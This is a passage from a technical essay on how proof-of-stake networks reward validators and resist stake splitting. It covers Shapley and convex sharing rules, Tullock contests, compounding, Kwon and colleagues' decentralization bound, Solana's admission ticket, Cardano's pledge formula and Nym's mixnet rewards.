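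$$\frac{5}{11} + \frac{1}{11} = \frac{6}{11} \approx 55\%$$

of one pool's reward. Moving two units is even better, at about 57%. Pool A had 2 units more than it needed, so it still receives its full reward after the holder withdraws them. In pool B, those units earn a share at the expense of the existing members.

Shapley sharing prevents this at the equilibria that Kiayias and colleagues construct, where no pool contains more than one large holder. Suppose a large holder with stake $a$ shares a pool with small holders who have $k$ units in total, where $k$ is at most $h$. The large holder's share is

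$$\frac{k + a - h}{k}.$$

The holder loses $1/k$ for each unit withdrawn from this pool and earns $1/l$ for each unit moved to a pool of small holders with $l$ units in total. At these equilibria, $l$ is at least as large as $k$, so the move doesn't increase the holder's total reward. In the example with a threshold of 3, $k$ is 2 and $l$ is 4, so by moving half a unit the holder loses a quarter of a reward and gains only an eighth. Moving stake to another large holder's pool doesn't increase the total either.

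This protection depends on which pools the other holders have joined. Take $h = 10$ again, with two large holders of 6 units each in one pool and small holders with 10 units in total in another. In the first pool, whichever large holder arrives second brings it up to the threshold, so each gets half. A holder who withdraws 1 unit still gets half, because the pool still needs both holders to reach the threshold, and earns another tenth by putting that unit in the other pool. Kiayias and colleagues point out that this arrangement is not an equilibrium, so it may never arise or may not last. But a network isn't guaranteed to be at an equilibrium, especially while stake is still moving.

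They also show that no scheme can prevent splitting everywhere if a member's payment depends only on the stakes in the pool and is strictly concave in the member's own stake over some range. A holder in that range can split their stake equally between two pools whose other members have the same stakes as those in their current pool. Dividing each pool's reward in proportion to squared stakes doesn't prevent this. Suppose two pools with equal rewards each contain ten small holders with 1 unit each. A holder who puts 6 units in one pool gets 36/46 of its reward, or about 78%. With 3 units in each pool, the same holder gets 9/19 of both rewards, which adds up to about 95% of one pool's reward. Squaring stakes deters splitting when all of a holder's nodes compete for the same reward, but here each pool has its own.

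If a pool's members share its reward in proportion to the square roots of their stakes, splitting is profitable even at the equilibria that Kiayias and colleagues construct. For example, with $h = 10$, a holder with 4 units can form a pool with nine holders of 1 unit each and get 2/11 of its reward, or about 18%. If the large holder instead sends one unit to each of four similar pools, each unit earns 1/12 of a pool's reward, for a total of about 33% of one pool's reward.

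Kiayias and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of computing shares could help deter splitting under the Shapley value. Under proportional sharing, a holder can find the best split by filling the emptiest pools first, but no efficient method is known for the Shapley value. This is a weak deterrent because a holder needs only a profitable split, not the best one.

### When holders choose how much to stake

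A convex rule also reduces the number of holders who find it worthwhile to stake. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, model Bitcoin mining as a Tullock contest, where miners share a prize in proportion to a power of their investments. The same model applies to staking if locking up tokens has a constant cost per token.

Suppose the prize is 1, the exponent is $r$, and a holder who stakes $q$ at a cost of $c$ per unit receives a share $p$. Raising $q$ by 1% raises the holder's weight by about $r$%. It raises their share by only about $r(1-p)$%, because the total weight grows as well. At the best choice of $q$, the extra reward equals the extra cost, so

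$$cq = r\,p\,(1-p).$$

The holder's profit is $p - r\,p\,(1-p)$, which is negative unless

$$p \geq 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

Arnosti and Weinberg give this as the minimum share for every participant. The shares add up to 1, so at most $r/(r-1)$ holders can take part. If $n$ equal holders take part, each has a share of $1/n$, and the condition becomes

$$r \leq \frac{n}{n-1}.$$

When each holder's share of the prize is proportional to the square of its stake, only two holders can take part. Each spends half the prize on staking and receives half of it, so neither makes a profit. If ten equal holders followed the same formula, each would spend 18% of the prize and receive 10%.

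The exponent that limits participation also determines how much a holder loses by splitting:

| Exponent $r$ | Weight lost by splitting into two equal nodes | Most holders who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.7% | 101 |
| 1.1 | 7% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |

A designer who wants a hundred independent holders could therefore penalize a two-way split by only about 0.7% of a holder's weight. The expense of running a second server might easily be a stronger deterrent.

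Above an exponent of 2, the contest has no stable outcome unless contestants randomise their choices. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves this, and its proof allows contestants to have different exponents. By the same bound, every active contestant would need more than half the total, so only one could be active. But a sole contestant wins the whole prize with any positive investment, and so always prefers to invest less. Once that investment is tiny, someone else can profitably enter.

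These limits assume that holders can stake any amount at a constant cost per unit. Real holders have limited funds, and those who plan to keep their tokens anyway may lose very little by locking them. More than two holders could then keep staking under squares, but the small ones would still leave first. In the running example with one large holder and sixty small ones, squares pay each small holder about 6% of what the proportional rule would. Small holders do better to withdraw if locking their stake costs more than this reduced reward.

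With an exponent of 1, the minimum share falls to zero, so only differences in cost limit how many holders take part. Arnosti and Weinberg show that if one participant's costs are 20% lower than another's and both take part, the one with lower costs must have at least 20% of the total.

### Luck and reinvested rewards

When holders reinvest their rewards, those rewards affect how much they can earn later. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) study this effect in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*. The network they consider chooses one winner per block, with chances proportional to stake, and adds the reward to the winner's stake. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after an urn from which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with more balls of the same colour.

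Each holder's expected share of the stake never changes in this process, but their actual share can change a lot. Suppose a network starts with 50 tokens and pays 50 tokens per block, which were Bitcoin's early figures. A holder with a third of the stake would have two-thirds after winning the first block, or a sixth after losing it. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still a third.

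Fanti and colleagues measure *equitability* as the variance of a holder's final share divided by $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the holder's initial share. This divisor is the largest possible variance, which occurs if the holder ends up with either everything or nothing. The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower values are more equitable. In the Bitcoin example it is 0.5, so the standard deviation of the holder's final share is about 33 percentage points.

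They then find that a *geometric* reward, which raises the total stake by the same percentage with every block, minimises this variance when the total reward and the number of blocks are fixed. If the network in the example pays 50,000 tokens over 1,000 blocks this way, the first block pays about 0.35 tokens and the last about 345. Early wins no longer matter much more than late ones, so the measure falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the standard deviation to about 10 percentage points.

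Geometric rewards grow over time regardless of a node's size, so expected rewards are still proportional to stake. Splitting stake doesn't change the holder's risk either, because their nodes' combined chance of winning is the same. Joining a pool does reduce that risk, as it does in Bitcoin mining. According to a formula in the paper, a holder with 1% of the stake who joins a pool with 10% reduces the variance of their final share by a factor of 11. A network can also limit the role of luck by starting with a large token supply relative to the rewards it pays.

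Fanti and colleagues assume that everyone reinvests their rewards and that nobody otherwise adds or withdraws stake. In their model, expected shares stay constant because each holder's chance of winning is proportional to stake. Under a convex rule, that chance is no longer proportional, so expected shares can change.

### Reinvestment under a convex rule

In *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization*, Ferraioli and colleagues study a network that gives a fixed reward to one winner per round. Each participant has a score that combines their stake with a measure of ability, such as the quality of their hardware. The chance of winning is proportional to this score raised to a power $\gamma$.

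With $\gamma = 1$, a participant's expected chance of winning stays at its first-round value, so on average the rule neither corrects nor worsens an unequal start. With $\gamma$ above 1 and a fixed weight on stake, a participant who starts far enough behind will probably never win a round, even if they are the most able.

A simplified case that ignores ability shows why. Suppose one holder has 40 tokens, another has 1, and each round pays one token. Under the squares rule, the small holder's chance of winning the first round is $1/(1 + 40^2)$. If they lose, their chance in the next round falls to $1/(1 + 41^2)$, and so on. These chances shrink so quickly that their sum over infinitely many rounds is about 0.025, so the small holder has about a 97.5% chance of never winning anything.

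Under the proportional rule, the small holder's chance of winning a round starts at 1/41 and falls to 1/42, 1/43 and so on. The sum of these chances grows without bound, so the small holder is certain to win eventually. The chance of at least one win in the first 40 rounds is one half.

Large holders' stakes also grow faster than small holders' if the network pays everyone a share in every round. When rewards are proportional to the square of stake, a node with 40 units earns 40 times as much per unit as a node with 1 unit, so with reinvestment its stake initially grows 40 times as fast in percentage terms. Mujaddiq's simulation shows the same effect over many rounds, with an index of concentration almost tripling under squared rewards. Reinvestment strengthens the deterrent to splitting, because a holder who splits gives up future growth as well as current income, but it also increases the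 advantage of being large.

Compounding may not be the main cause of concentration in existing networks. Ferraioli and colleagues cite an empirical study that attributes concentration to holders entering and leaving rather than to large stakes growing disproportionately. This is consistent with their own findings and those of Fanti and colleagues on proportional rewards, but it provides little evidence about how a convex rule would behave.

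### When a network reacts to concentration

Ferraioli and colleagues also let the token's value depend on how widely stake appears to be spread. Large holders may then sit out a round, because taking part would make the network look more concentrated and reduce the value of the tokens they already own. In this part of the model, the most extreme rule always rewards the most able participant. If holders look only one round ahead, it eventually leaves the network with the lowest possible decentralisation.

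Sharing rewards equally prevents that decline but encourages splitting. In one example, four holders have 9, 4, 2 and 2 tokens, each round pays 1 token, and the token's value equals the Nakamoto coefficient of the participating stake, with a threshold of one half. The largest holder has three options:

| Choice | Tokens after the round | Token value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part with one node | 9.25 | 1 | 9.25 |
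| Sit out | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Take part with two equal nodes | 9.4 | 2 | 18.8 |

Splitting gives this holder two of the five equal payments. It also doubles the value of their existing tokens, because the network no longer appears to have a majority owner. The second gain is far larger and doesn't depend on nodes being paid equally. Under a convex rule, splitting might reduce the holder's reward, but if the market values a network by counting its nodes, the rise in the token's price could easily make up for the loss.

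Ferraioli and colleagues propose a rule that responds to concentration while still favouring ability. The network simulates what would happen if holders considering sitting out could foresee how stake would spread if they did. It then works out which participant the rule that favours the most able would choose one round later in that simulation, and rewards that participant. If the network starts above a certain level of decentralisation and the most able holder's participation does no harm, the proposed rule keeps it above that level.

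The proposed rule is not splitting-proof in general. A holder whose participation would reduce the token's value can divide into several nodes that make the network look less concentrated, and one of those nodes may still have enough ability to win. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that the rule is splitting-proof provided that, for every such holder, the most able node in their preferred split ranks below the next participant. They expect splitting to be less of a problem when competition is strong, since a node weakened by the split is then more likely to lose to a rival.

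This condition relies on the assumption that splitting divides ability as well as stake, so the new nodes' abilities add up to no more than the original node's. That is reasonable for computing capacity, which two nodes on one machine have to share. It is less convincing for a fast network connection, because several nodes on one well-placed machine can all have the same short delay.

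## Charging for each extra node, and what cannot be done without knowing who owns it

A network can also keep its reward rule and make extra nodes expensive. A fixed cost applies to every node, while a Sybil cost applies only to a holder's second and later nodes. Either can deter splitting, but a fixed cost can drive out small holders first.

This example uses the square-root rule again, with one holder of 40 units, sixty holders of 1 unit each and a pot of 100. The table shows the large holder's most profitable number of nodes if the minimum node size is 1 unit and all the small holders keep their nodes running.

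| Charge | Large holder's best number of nodes | Large holder's profit | Each small holder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 1 per node | 9 | 15.0 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 per node | 5 | 11.6 | −0.15 |
| 3.5 per node | 1 | 6.0 | −1.99 |
| 3.5 per node after the first | 1 | 9.5 | 1.51 |

The large holder earns about 3.44 more before costs by opening a second node, so a fixed charge per node has to exceed that amount to prevent the split. But a small holder earns only about 1.5 in total and would leave at a much lower charge.

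Their departure also makes splitting profitable again. With a fixed cost of 3.5, small holders leave until the remaining 17 of the sixty can cover their costs. The large holder now has fewer rivals for the same pot, so it does best with three nodes. Its share of the staked tokens has risen from 40% to about 70%.

The charge in the last row avoids all this, but the network can collect it only if it knows which nodes have the same owner. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a puzzle every new node must solve could not replace the charge, because the puzzle takes the same work whether or not its solver already runs a node. In practice, large holders may even pay less for each extra node, because their nodes can share staff and monitoring.

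### A definition of equal power

Kwon and colleagues ask whether any reward rule could lead a network to the point where many independent holders run nodes and all have similar power. They measure a holder's power by the total stake in the nodes they run, including stake that others have delegated to them. A network is *(m, ε, δ)-decentralized* if it meets two requirements:

- At least $m$ holders run nodes.
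- The most powerful of them has at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the power of the holder at the $\delta$-th percentile.

With $\delta = 15$, the second requirement compares the largest holder with the one at the 15th percentile of power among those running nodes. With $\delta = 0$, it compares the largest with the smallest. If all 61 holders in the running example run their own nodes, the largest has 40 times the power of the smallest, so the network is (61, 39, 0)-decentralized. Full decentralization means that $m$ is large while $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

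Kwon and colleagues prove that a network will reach this state with probability 1, from any starting point, if it satisfies four conditions:

1. At least $m$ nodes make a profit.
2. Holders can't earn more by combining their stake in fewer nodes, if that would leave fewer than $m$ holders running nodes.
3. No holder at or above the $\delta$-th percentile earns more from several nodes than from one, after any Sybil cost.
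4. Over time, the ratio between the largest node and the node at the $\delta$-th percentile settles at or below $1 + \varepsilon$.

The first two conditions keep enough separate holders in the network. The third makes each of the larger nodes correspond to one holder, so when the fourth evens out stake across the nodes, it also evens out stake across their holders.

A convex rule satisfies the third condition without any Sybil cost, but it fails the second because it encourages merging, and the fourth because it widens the gap between large and small nodes.

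The square-root rule meets every condition except the third, which is met if the Sybil cost is large enough. In the running example, a charge of 3.44 for each node after the first is enough at the start. The necessary charge falls as the small holders catch up, and about 0.7 is enough once all 61 have equal stakes. Kwon and colleagues show that many other rules also work, provided that a larger node always earns more in total but less per unit of stake.

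### The upper bound without a Sybil cost

The conditions conflict if a second node costs its owner no more than it would cost anyone else. Kwon and colleagues prove that if every node makes a profit and nobody gains by delegating or splitting, each node's expected profit must be proportional to its stake. Chen and colleagues derived the same form for rewards, whereas this result applies to profit after costs.

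If the square-root rule also shrank the pot whenever the number of nodes rose, a large holder would lose by opening more nodes. But holders would also gain by closing nodes and delegating to one another, which breaks the second condition.

Under proportional profit, a small holder can catch up only by luck. Suppose there are two holders, one starts with a ten-thousandth of the other's stake, and every round pays the same total reward, which both reinvest. The small holder's expected share of the stake stays at about 0.01%. If its probability of ending up with half is $q$, its expected share is at least $q/2$, so $q$ is at most about 0.02%.

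Kwon and colleagues' bound is more general because it still applies when the network can choose how the lottery works, for instance by giving small nodes frequent small prizes and large nodes rare big ones. Kwon and colleagues also prove that rules outside the proportional family can't achieve a higher probability. Correcting an unequal distribution requires knowing what the distribution is, and the network's records show this only if each holder runs one node.

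The bound approaches zero as the initial gap between rich and poor grows. In a simulation where the holder at the chosen percentile started with a ten-thousandth of the richest holder's resources, the probability of ever reaching equality was below about 0.001%.

To see how large the gap might be in practice, Kwon and colleagues looked at the computing power of miners in Slush, a Bitcoin mining pool. The smallest miner had less than $10^{-8}$ of the largest miner's power, the miner at the 15th percentile had less than $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the median miner had about 1/16,000.

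These figures measure computing power in one pool, not the wealth of everyone who might join a network. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. Even if the median miner's ratio were a hundred times higher, the chance of equality in the two-holder argument would still be only about 1%. The assumption that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their profit is more questionable, because real holders also buy more stake, sell it and leave.

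Brünjes and colleagues accept that this kind of decentralization is impossible with anonymous users, but they dispute the goal. They call equal power for all participants "significantly more demanding" than their own ideal, in which power is proportional to stake. A holder with 40% of the stake should then have 40% of the influence, and splitting matters mainly if it gives that holder more than 40%.

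Kwon and colleagues compare the people who run a network's nodes to a government. In their view, the rich can own as much of the currency as they like and invest in businesses that use the network, as long as they don't dominate the group that runs it. This view and the proportional one are both coherent, but only the proportional one is compatible with letting anyone join under any number of names.

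### The top 100 coins in 2018

Kwon and colleagues also checked the 100 largest cryptocurrencies of September 2018 against their conditions. The list included 44 proof-of-work coins, 22 proof-of-stake coins and 11 that used delegated proof-of-stake, where holders vote for a limited number of nodes that receive equal pay. No coin on the list that let anyone run a node had a full Sybil cost.

Most proof-of-work and proof-of-stake coins paid proportional rewards, so the cost of each node discouraged splitting but encouraged pooling. Four addresses had produced half of the last 10,000 Bitcoin blocks, and three had done the same on Ethereum, which still used proof-of-work.

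A few coins paid no rewards. This removes the incentive to split stake, but also most of the incentive to take part. In one of them, BridgeCoin, a single address produced every block.

The delegated networks looked far more equal. On most of them, the elected nodes produced almost the same number of blocks each. But equal pay per node rewards splitting, and Kwon and colleagues found signs of common ownership on three of these networks:

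- On GXChain, two accounts had created all 21 active nodes, one of them 16 and the other 5.
- On Asch, 80 of the 87 active nodes had names from two numbered series. They had registered in batches, received their starting funds from a few shared addresses, and sent money to the same address at almost the same time.
- On Ark, a node called biz_classic sent one of its voters a message recommending a switch to biz_private for higher payouts.

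The Asch evidence is the strongest, since unrelated operators are unlikely to coordinate their payments that way. On GXChain, an account could have created nodes on behalf of other people. But if the two accounts did control the nodes they created, an operator held 76% of the places in a network that appeared almost perfectly equal.

### Minimum stakes, hardware and voting fees

Several real networks make nodes costly, but they do it with fixed costs or with deposits, which everyone has to pay.

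A minimum stake is a deposit that the holder gets back, so it costs only what the tokens could have earned elsewhere. That cost is the same whether a holder puts forty minimum stakes in one node or splits them across forty. The minimum therefore limits how many nodes a holder can open but doesn't make a permitted split less profitable.

A minimum stake keeps small holders from running their own nodes. Brünjes and colleagues criticised an early Ethereum proposal to require at least 1,500 ETH, then worth more than $370,000, because many people couldn't have afforded it. They also warned that with a very low minimum, someone with a small fraction of all tokens could control the network if most holders don't take part.

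Hardware is a fixed cost for each node, so running one node instead of $m$ saves the cost of $m-1$ nodes. This saving encourages separate operators to merge as much as it deters a single operator from splitting. According to Blockworks, one new node on Solana cost around $1,400 a month to run, even with help towards its voting costs. Ten such operators could save $12,600 a month by sharing a single node.

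On Solana, voting used to cost more than hardware for many operators, because each vote was a transaction with its own fee. SolanaFloor's *Do We Need to Be Worried About Solana's Declining Validator Count?* (2025) puts these fees at up to 394 SOL a year, then worth about $76,000. Blockworks reported one small operator's estimate that a node needed roughly 65,000 SOL of stake to break even if it paid its own voting fees, but only about 6,000 if someone else covered them.

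The number of Solana nodes fell from about 2,560 in early 2023 to 906 in late 2025. Voting fees probably contributed, but they can't fully explain the drop. SolanaFloor reports that the Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, was also cutting its subsidies, and that staking pools were removing operators who exploited users' trades. More than half of the remaining nodes still had the Foundation's support.

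### Solana's admission ticket

Solana replaced voting fees with a flat charge in October 2026. According to the Solana Foundation's *BLS Pubkey and the Validator Admission Ticket* (2026), each node now pays 0.8 SOL per *epoch*, the period for which the set of active nodes stays fixed. The network destroys the payment, and a node that can't pay is left out of the next epoch. Only the 2,000 nodes with the most stake can take part.

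*SIMD-0326*, the 2025 proposal by Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer for the new voting system, had suggested a ticket of 1.6 SOL, compared with voting costs of about 2 SOL per epoch. The Foundation compares its 0.8 SOL ticket with old voting costs of about 1 SOL. Each ticket is about 80% of the costs it was meant to replace, so the lower figure doesn't look like a concession to small operators.

Solana Compass' *What Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade Changes* puts the charge at about 0.8 SOL a day, or 290 SOL a year. That is 2.9% of stake a year for a node with 10,000 SOL and 0.03% for one with 1 million SOL. Splitting the million among ten nodes would raise the cost to only 0.3%. The charge therefore weighs heavily on small nodes but does little to deter a large holder from splitting. Because Solana pays rewards in proportion to stake, however, even a weak deterrent is enough unless the holder has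 some other reason to split.

In the discussion of *SIMD-0326*, the designers worried less about splitting than about 10,000 new nodes suddenly joining, which they said might happen if voting became free.

One participant objected that a flat ticket protects existing operators from newcomers, and suggested two alternatives. Kniep and colleagues replied that both would make splitting easier:

- **Fees by size class**, such as 0.5, 1 and 3 SOL for small, medium and large nodes. The owner of a large node could replace it with two medium ones and pay 2 SOL instead of 3.
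- **Fees in proportion to stake.** A holder would pay the same total for any number of nodes, so large operators could split into many medium-sized nodes and take all the available places.

The designers also raised the idea of a ticket whose price would rise when there were too many nodes and fall when there were too few. They thought 30 to 50 nodes, each with 1% to 5% of the stake, would be best for security and performance. But the price would depend on the number of nodes, regardless of who owned them. A holder who opened ten more nodes would push up the price for everyone, and the operators with the lowest profits would leave first.

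The effect of a fee also depends on where the money goes. Under the old system, the network destroyed half of each voting fee and paid the other half to the nodes that produced blocks, roughly in proportion to stake. A critic of the ticket calculated that with about a thousand nodes, an operator with 0.2% of the stake got back as much as it paid. Larger operators got back more than they paid, so the old fee moved money from small nodes to large ones. The critic objected that destroying the full ticket price takes money from operators and benefits people who don't stake, but agreed with the designers that small operators would be better off than under the old system.

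The ticket price is still not settled. DL News reported that Qazi and Narula had proposed lowering it from the 1.6 SOL (about $350) then planned, so that more operators could make a profit.

### Checking identities

A registrar that knows who owns each node can impose a true Sybil cost by charging extra for a second node or refusing to register it. It can also refuse anyone else, so the network is no longer open. Kwon and colleagues see this as a contradiction, since people build such networks to avoid depending on a trusted party. Five of the coins they surveyed had already given up openness, and only parties chosen by the coin's foundation ran their nodes.

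Some networks rely on voters instead of a registrar. The delegated networks EOS and TRON encouraged candidates to publish a website, their technical specifications and the names of their team, so that voters who want independent operators can avoid candidates who appear to be the same party. Kwon and colleagues count this as a partial Sybil cost, because inventing several teams takes some effort but a rich holder can still do it. This approach also depends on voters caring who runs the nodes, and the Polkadot debate showed that they have little incentive to find out.

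Reputation is harder to divide than money, so a network could base influence on reputation instead. But people can judge a reputation only if they know whose it is. GoChain, which required its nodes to have a high reputation, let only companies run them. A newcomer with no record would struggle to join any such network, however much stake they had.

Proof of personhood is meant to verify that each account belongs to a different human without identifying that human. Kwon and colleagues discuss a related scheme, in which participants solve puzzles that are easy for people but hard for computers. People differ much less in this ability than in wealth, but a rich participant can hire others to solve more puzzles.

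On Idena, hiring someone cost between $2 and $14 per account every few weeks. An honest participant doesn't have to hire anyone, so this is a Sybil cost, but it is very small. In the square-root example, each extra node has to cost about 3.44% of the pot to deter the large holder. Even at $14 per account, hiring costs would be enough only if the whole network paid out less than about $410 over the same few weeks. Larger networks that avoid checking identities have turned to an operator's pledge instead.

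## Capping pools and rewarding the operator's own stake

A token pledged to one pool can't back another, so an operator with ten pools has to divide their own stake among them. Brünjes and colleagues used this fact to design a reward scheme that caps the size of pools and pays a bonus for the operator's pledge. Cardano has used this scheme since July 2020, according to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2024).

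The designer chooses two numbers. The first is $k$, the target number of pools, which sets the cap at $B = 1/k$ of all stake. The second is $\alpha$, which determines how much the pledge matters; at $\alpha = 0$, the pledge has no effect.

### The reward formula

Suppose that the pot is $R$ and that a pool at the cap has a pledge of $\lambda$, measured as a fraction of all stake. The pool earns

$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha}\,(B + \alpha\lambda).$$

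Stake above a pool's cap adds nothing to its rewards. For example, with $k = 10$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and a pot of 130 tokens, $R/(1+\alpha)$ is 100. A full pool, which has 10% of all stake, earns 10 tokens if the pledge is negligible, 11.2 if the operator has pledged 4% of all stake, and 13 if the operator owns the whole pool. The network pays out the whole pot only if there are ten pools of the last kind.

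For a pool with total stake $\sigma$ below the cap, the formula is

$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha}\left[\sigma + \alpha\lambda \cdot \frac{\sigma - \lambda\,(1 - \sigma/B)}{B}\right].$$

Brünjes and colleagues considered two other versions of the bonus before settling on the last fraction. The first was a bonus of $\alpha\lambda$ for pools of every size, but this gives a small pool with a large pledge its whole bonus before anyone has joined, and they found that it could lead to very large pools. They then multiplied the bonus by $(\sigma - \lambda)/B$, the delegated stake as a fraction of the cap, but a pledged token would then be worth less in a full pool with a large pledge than in one with a small pledge. The final formula gives every full pool the same bonus per pledged token.

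Operators choose their own *margin*, which is the percentage of the pool's reward that they take after recovering its running cost.

### How operators compete for delegators

Without a cap, proportional rewards and fixed running costs lead to a single pool. A cap alone doesn't prevent this if delegators look only at each pool's current size. A new pool spends most of its small reward on its operator's costs, so even an overfull pool may pay its members more.

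A similar problem arises if operators assume their delegators will stay whatever they charge. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player considers changing their own choice while everyone else's stays fixed. An operator would then always raise the margin to 100%, because no delegators would leave in response.

Brünjes and colleagues therefore assume that players are far-sighted. Delegators judge each pool by what it would pay if it were full. They expect the $k$ most attractive pools to fill up and the others to lose their members. What a full pool can share out depends on its *potential profit*, which is its reward at the cap minus its running cost $c$:

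$$P = \frac{R}{1+\alpha}\,(B + \alpha\lambda) - c.$$

Delegators compare pools by $(1 - m)P$, where $m$ is the operator's margin and $P$ is the pool's potential profit. An operator with a higher $P$ can always offer delegators a better deal than a rival with a lower one, so potential profit determines who runs the pools.

The main theorem assumes that no player has more stake than the cap or runs more than one pool. It states that the game has an equilibrium with exactly $k$ full pools, run by the $k$ players with the highest potential profit, who pledge all their stake. Each operator sets the margin as high as possible without making the pool less attractive than the best excluded candidate's pool would be with no margin. If that candidate's potential profit is $P^*$, the margin is

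$$m = 1 - \frac{P^*}{P}.$$

Delegators earn the same rate in every pool, and operators earn this rate on their own stake, plus $P - P^*$. In the example, suppose each pool costs 1 token to run and the best excluded candidate could pledge 1% of all stake. That candidate's potential profit, $P^*$, is $10 + 0.3 - 1 = 9.3$. An operator who pledges 4% has a potential profit, $P$, of 10.2, so they can charge a margin of about 9% and earn 0.9 tokens more than they would by delegating.

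In this equilibrium, operators gain nothing by lying about their costs, because an operator who declares a higher cost has to lower their margin enough to cancel the gain.

The theorem doesn't rule out other, worse equilibria, but simulations with 100 players and a target of ten pools did reach the predicted outcome. Starting with no pools, players changed their choices one at a time until nobody could gain any more, and the result was ten full pools. Who ran them depended on running costs and on $\alpha$:

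| Running cost, as a share of a full pool's reward before the bonus | $\alpha$ | Operators of the ten pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | 0.5 | The ten richest players |
| 50–100% | 0.02 | The ten players with the lowest costs |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | The eight with the lowest costs, the richest player and the fifth richest |

The simulated players were also far-sighted, whereas real delegators may choose a pool once and never look again. Brünjes and colleagues suggest letting changes of delegation take effect only at set times, so that delegators have to think about where everyone else will go. That might make attentive delegators more far-sighted, but it wouldn't get the rest to revisit their choice.

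### Dividing a pledge among several pools

When every pool is full, the bonus is linear in the pledge. In the example, one pool with a 4% pledge earns a bonus of 1.2 tokens, and two pools with 2% each earn 0.6 apiece, so splitting the pledge doesn't reduce the total bonus. But splitting lowers each pool's potential profit, so delegators rank each pool lower.

If the best excluded candidate could pledge 3% instead of 1%, their potential profit would be 9.9. Two pools with pledges of 2% and separate running costs would have only 9.6 each, so both would fall out of the top ten and lose their delegators. With the weaker candidate, both pools stay in the top ten, and the result depends on what the second one costs to run:

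| Operator's choice | Potential profit of each pool | Total gain over delegating |
|---|---|---|
| One pool with a 4% pledge | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| Two pools with 2% each, on separate servers | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Two pools with 2% each, on one server that costs 1 token in total | 10.1 | 1.6 |

With separate servers, the operator loses by splitting even though both pools fill up, because each pool has to match the best excluded candidate's offer. With a shared server, the operator nearly doubles the gain. (The table keeps that candidate's offer fixed. In practice, the second pool would push out a rival, who might then be a stronger excluded candidate.)

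An extra pool on a shared server raises the operator's gain by the excluded candidate's running cost minus that candidate's pledge bonus, or $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ tokens here. Splitting is therefore profitable until $\alpha$ is high enough for the candidate's bonus to exceed their cost. In the example, this requires an $\alpha$ above 1 if the reward before the bonus stays at 10.

Brünjes and colleagues prove a more general limit. An operator who wants $t$ full pools in equilibrium, all on a server with a total cost of $\tilde{c}$, needs at least this fraction of all stake:

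$$t\left[s^* - \frac{c_{\max} - \tilde{c}/t}{R}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

Here $s^*$ is the stake of the strongest rival the operator must displace, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest running cost among the other players. If costs are small compared with the pot, the operator needs roughly $t$ times that rival's stake. Brünjes and colleagues argue that a requirement proportional to the number of pools is the best any scheme can achieve when holders are anonymous.

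This can still leave a network exposed to someone who wants control more than profit. In a numerical example with ten pools and $\alpha = 0.5$, the relevant rival has about 2% of all stake. If an attacker declares costs 10% lower than that rival's, they need about 9.9% of the stake to run five of the ten pools. By the same formula, an attacker who declared no costs would need about 8.9%. In either case, the attacker could control half the network with less than a tenth of the stake, because delegators would supply the rest.

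The protection disappears when $\alpha$ is small. Against the same rival, an attacker who declared no costs would need no stake once $\alpha$ fell below about 0.04. But a high $\alpha$ favors rich operators, because a pool that belongs entirely to its operator earns $1 + \alpha$ times as much as an equally large pool with no pledge. Brünjes and colleagues leave the designer to choose between equal treatment of rich and poor operators and resistance to splitting.

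### The convex curve below the cap

The formula treats a private pool, which contains only its operator's stake, quite differently from a full pool with delegators. Let the operator's stake be $x$, with $x \leq B$. Then $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ both equal $x$, and the top of the last fraction becomes

$$x - x\left(1 - \frac{x}{B}\right) = \frac{x^2}{B}.$$

Dividing by $B$ and multiplying by $\alpha x$ gives the bonus. Apart from the constant $R/(1+\alpha)$, the pool's reward is

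$$f(x) = x + \frac{\alpha x^3}{B^2}.$$

This curve is convex and starts at zero, so splitting a private pool that is no larger than the cap always reduces its reward. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a full private pool earns $1.3B$. Two half-size pools earn

$$2\left(\frac{B}{2} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{B}{8}\right) = 1.075B,$$

which is about 17% less. The loss can't exceed 23%, however many pools the operator opens, because the proportional part of the reward is the same after any split. For a holder with a tenth of the cap, splitting in two costs only about 0.2%.

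The curve also rewards merging: two operators with half-size private pools would earn 21% more by combining them.

A pool with delegators can also be on a convex part of the curve if it isn't full. When the pledge is a small part of the pool, the bonus is roughly $\alpha\lambda\sigma/B$. An operator who divides both the pledge and the delegated stake equally between two pools earns a quarter of the original bonus from each, or half in total. To recover the whole bonus, the operator has to attract enough new delegators to make each pool as large as the original.

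Splitting raises a holder's reward once their stake exceeds the cap. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a holder with stake $2B$ earns $1.3B$ from one private pool and $2.6B$ from two. In the running example, with a target of ten pools, the holder of 40 units would fill four private pools and collect 40% of the pot before costs, the same share as under the proportional rule.

### Nym's quadratic bonus

The Nym network hides who is communicating with whom by sending data through layers of relays, called mix nodes, that shuffle the packets they receive. Splitting threatens this privacy because an operator with a node in every layer could follow some packets from end to end. Nym puts nodes known to share an operator in the same layer, but this doesn't stop operators who hide that their nodes are connected.

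Diaz, Halpin and Kiayias, in *Reward Sharing for Mixnets*, adapt the Cardano scheme to this setting. A node with stake $\sigma$ and pledge $\lambda$, both up to the cap, earns

$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha} \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma}{B}\,(\omega + \alpha\lambda),$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of packets it handles correctly and $\omega$ is its share of the network's work. For a private node with perfect performance and an average share of the work, $\omega$ equals $B$. Leaving out the same constant as before, its reward is

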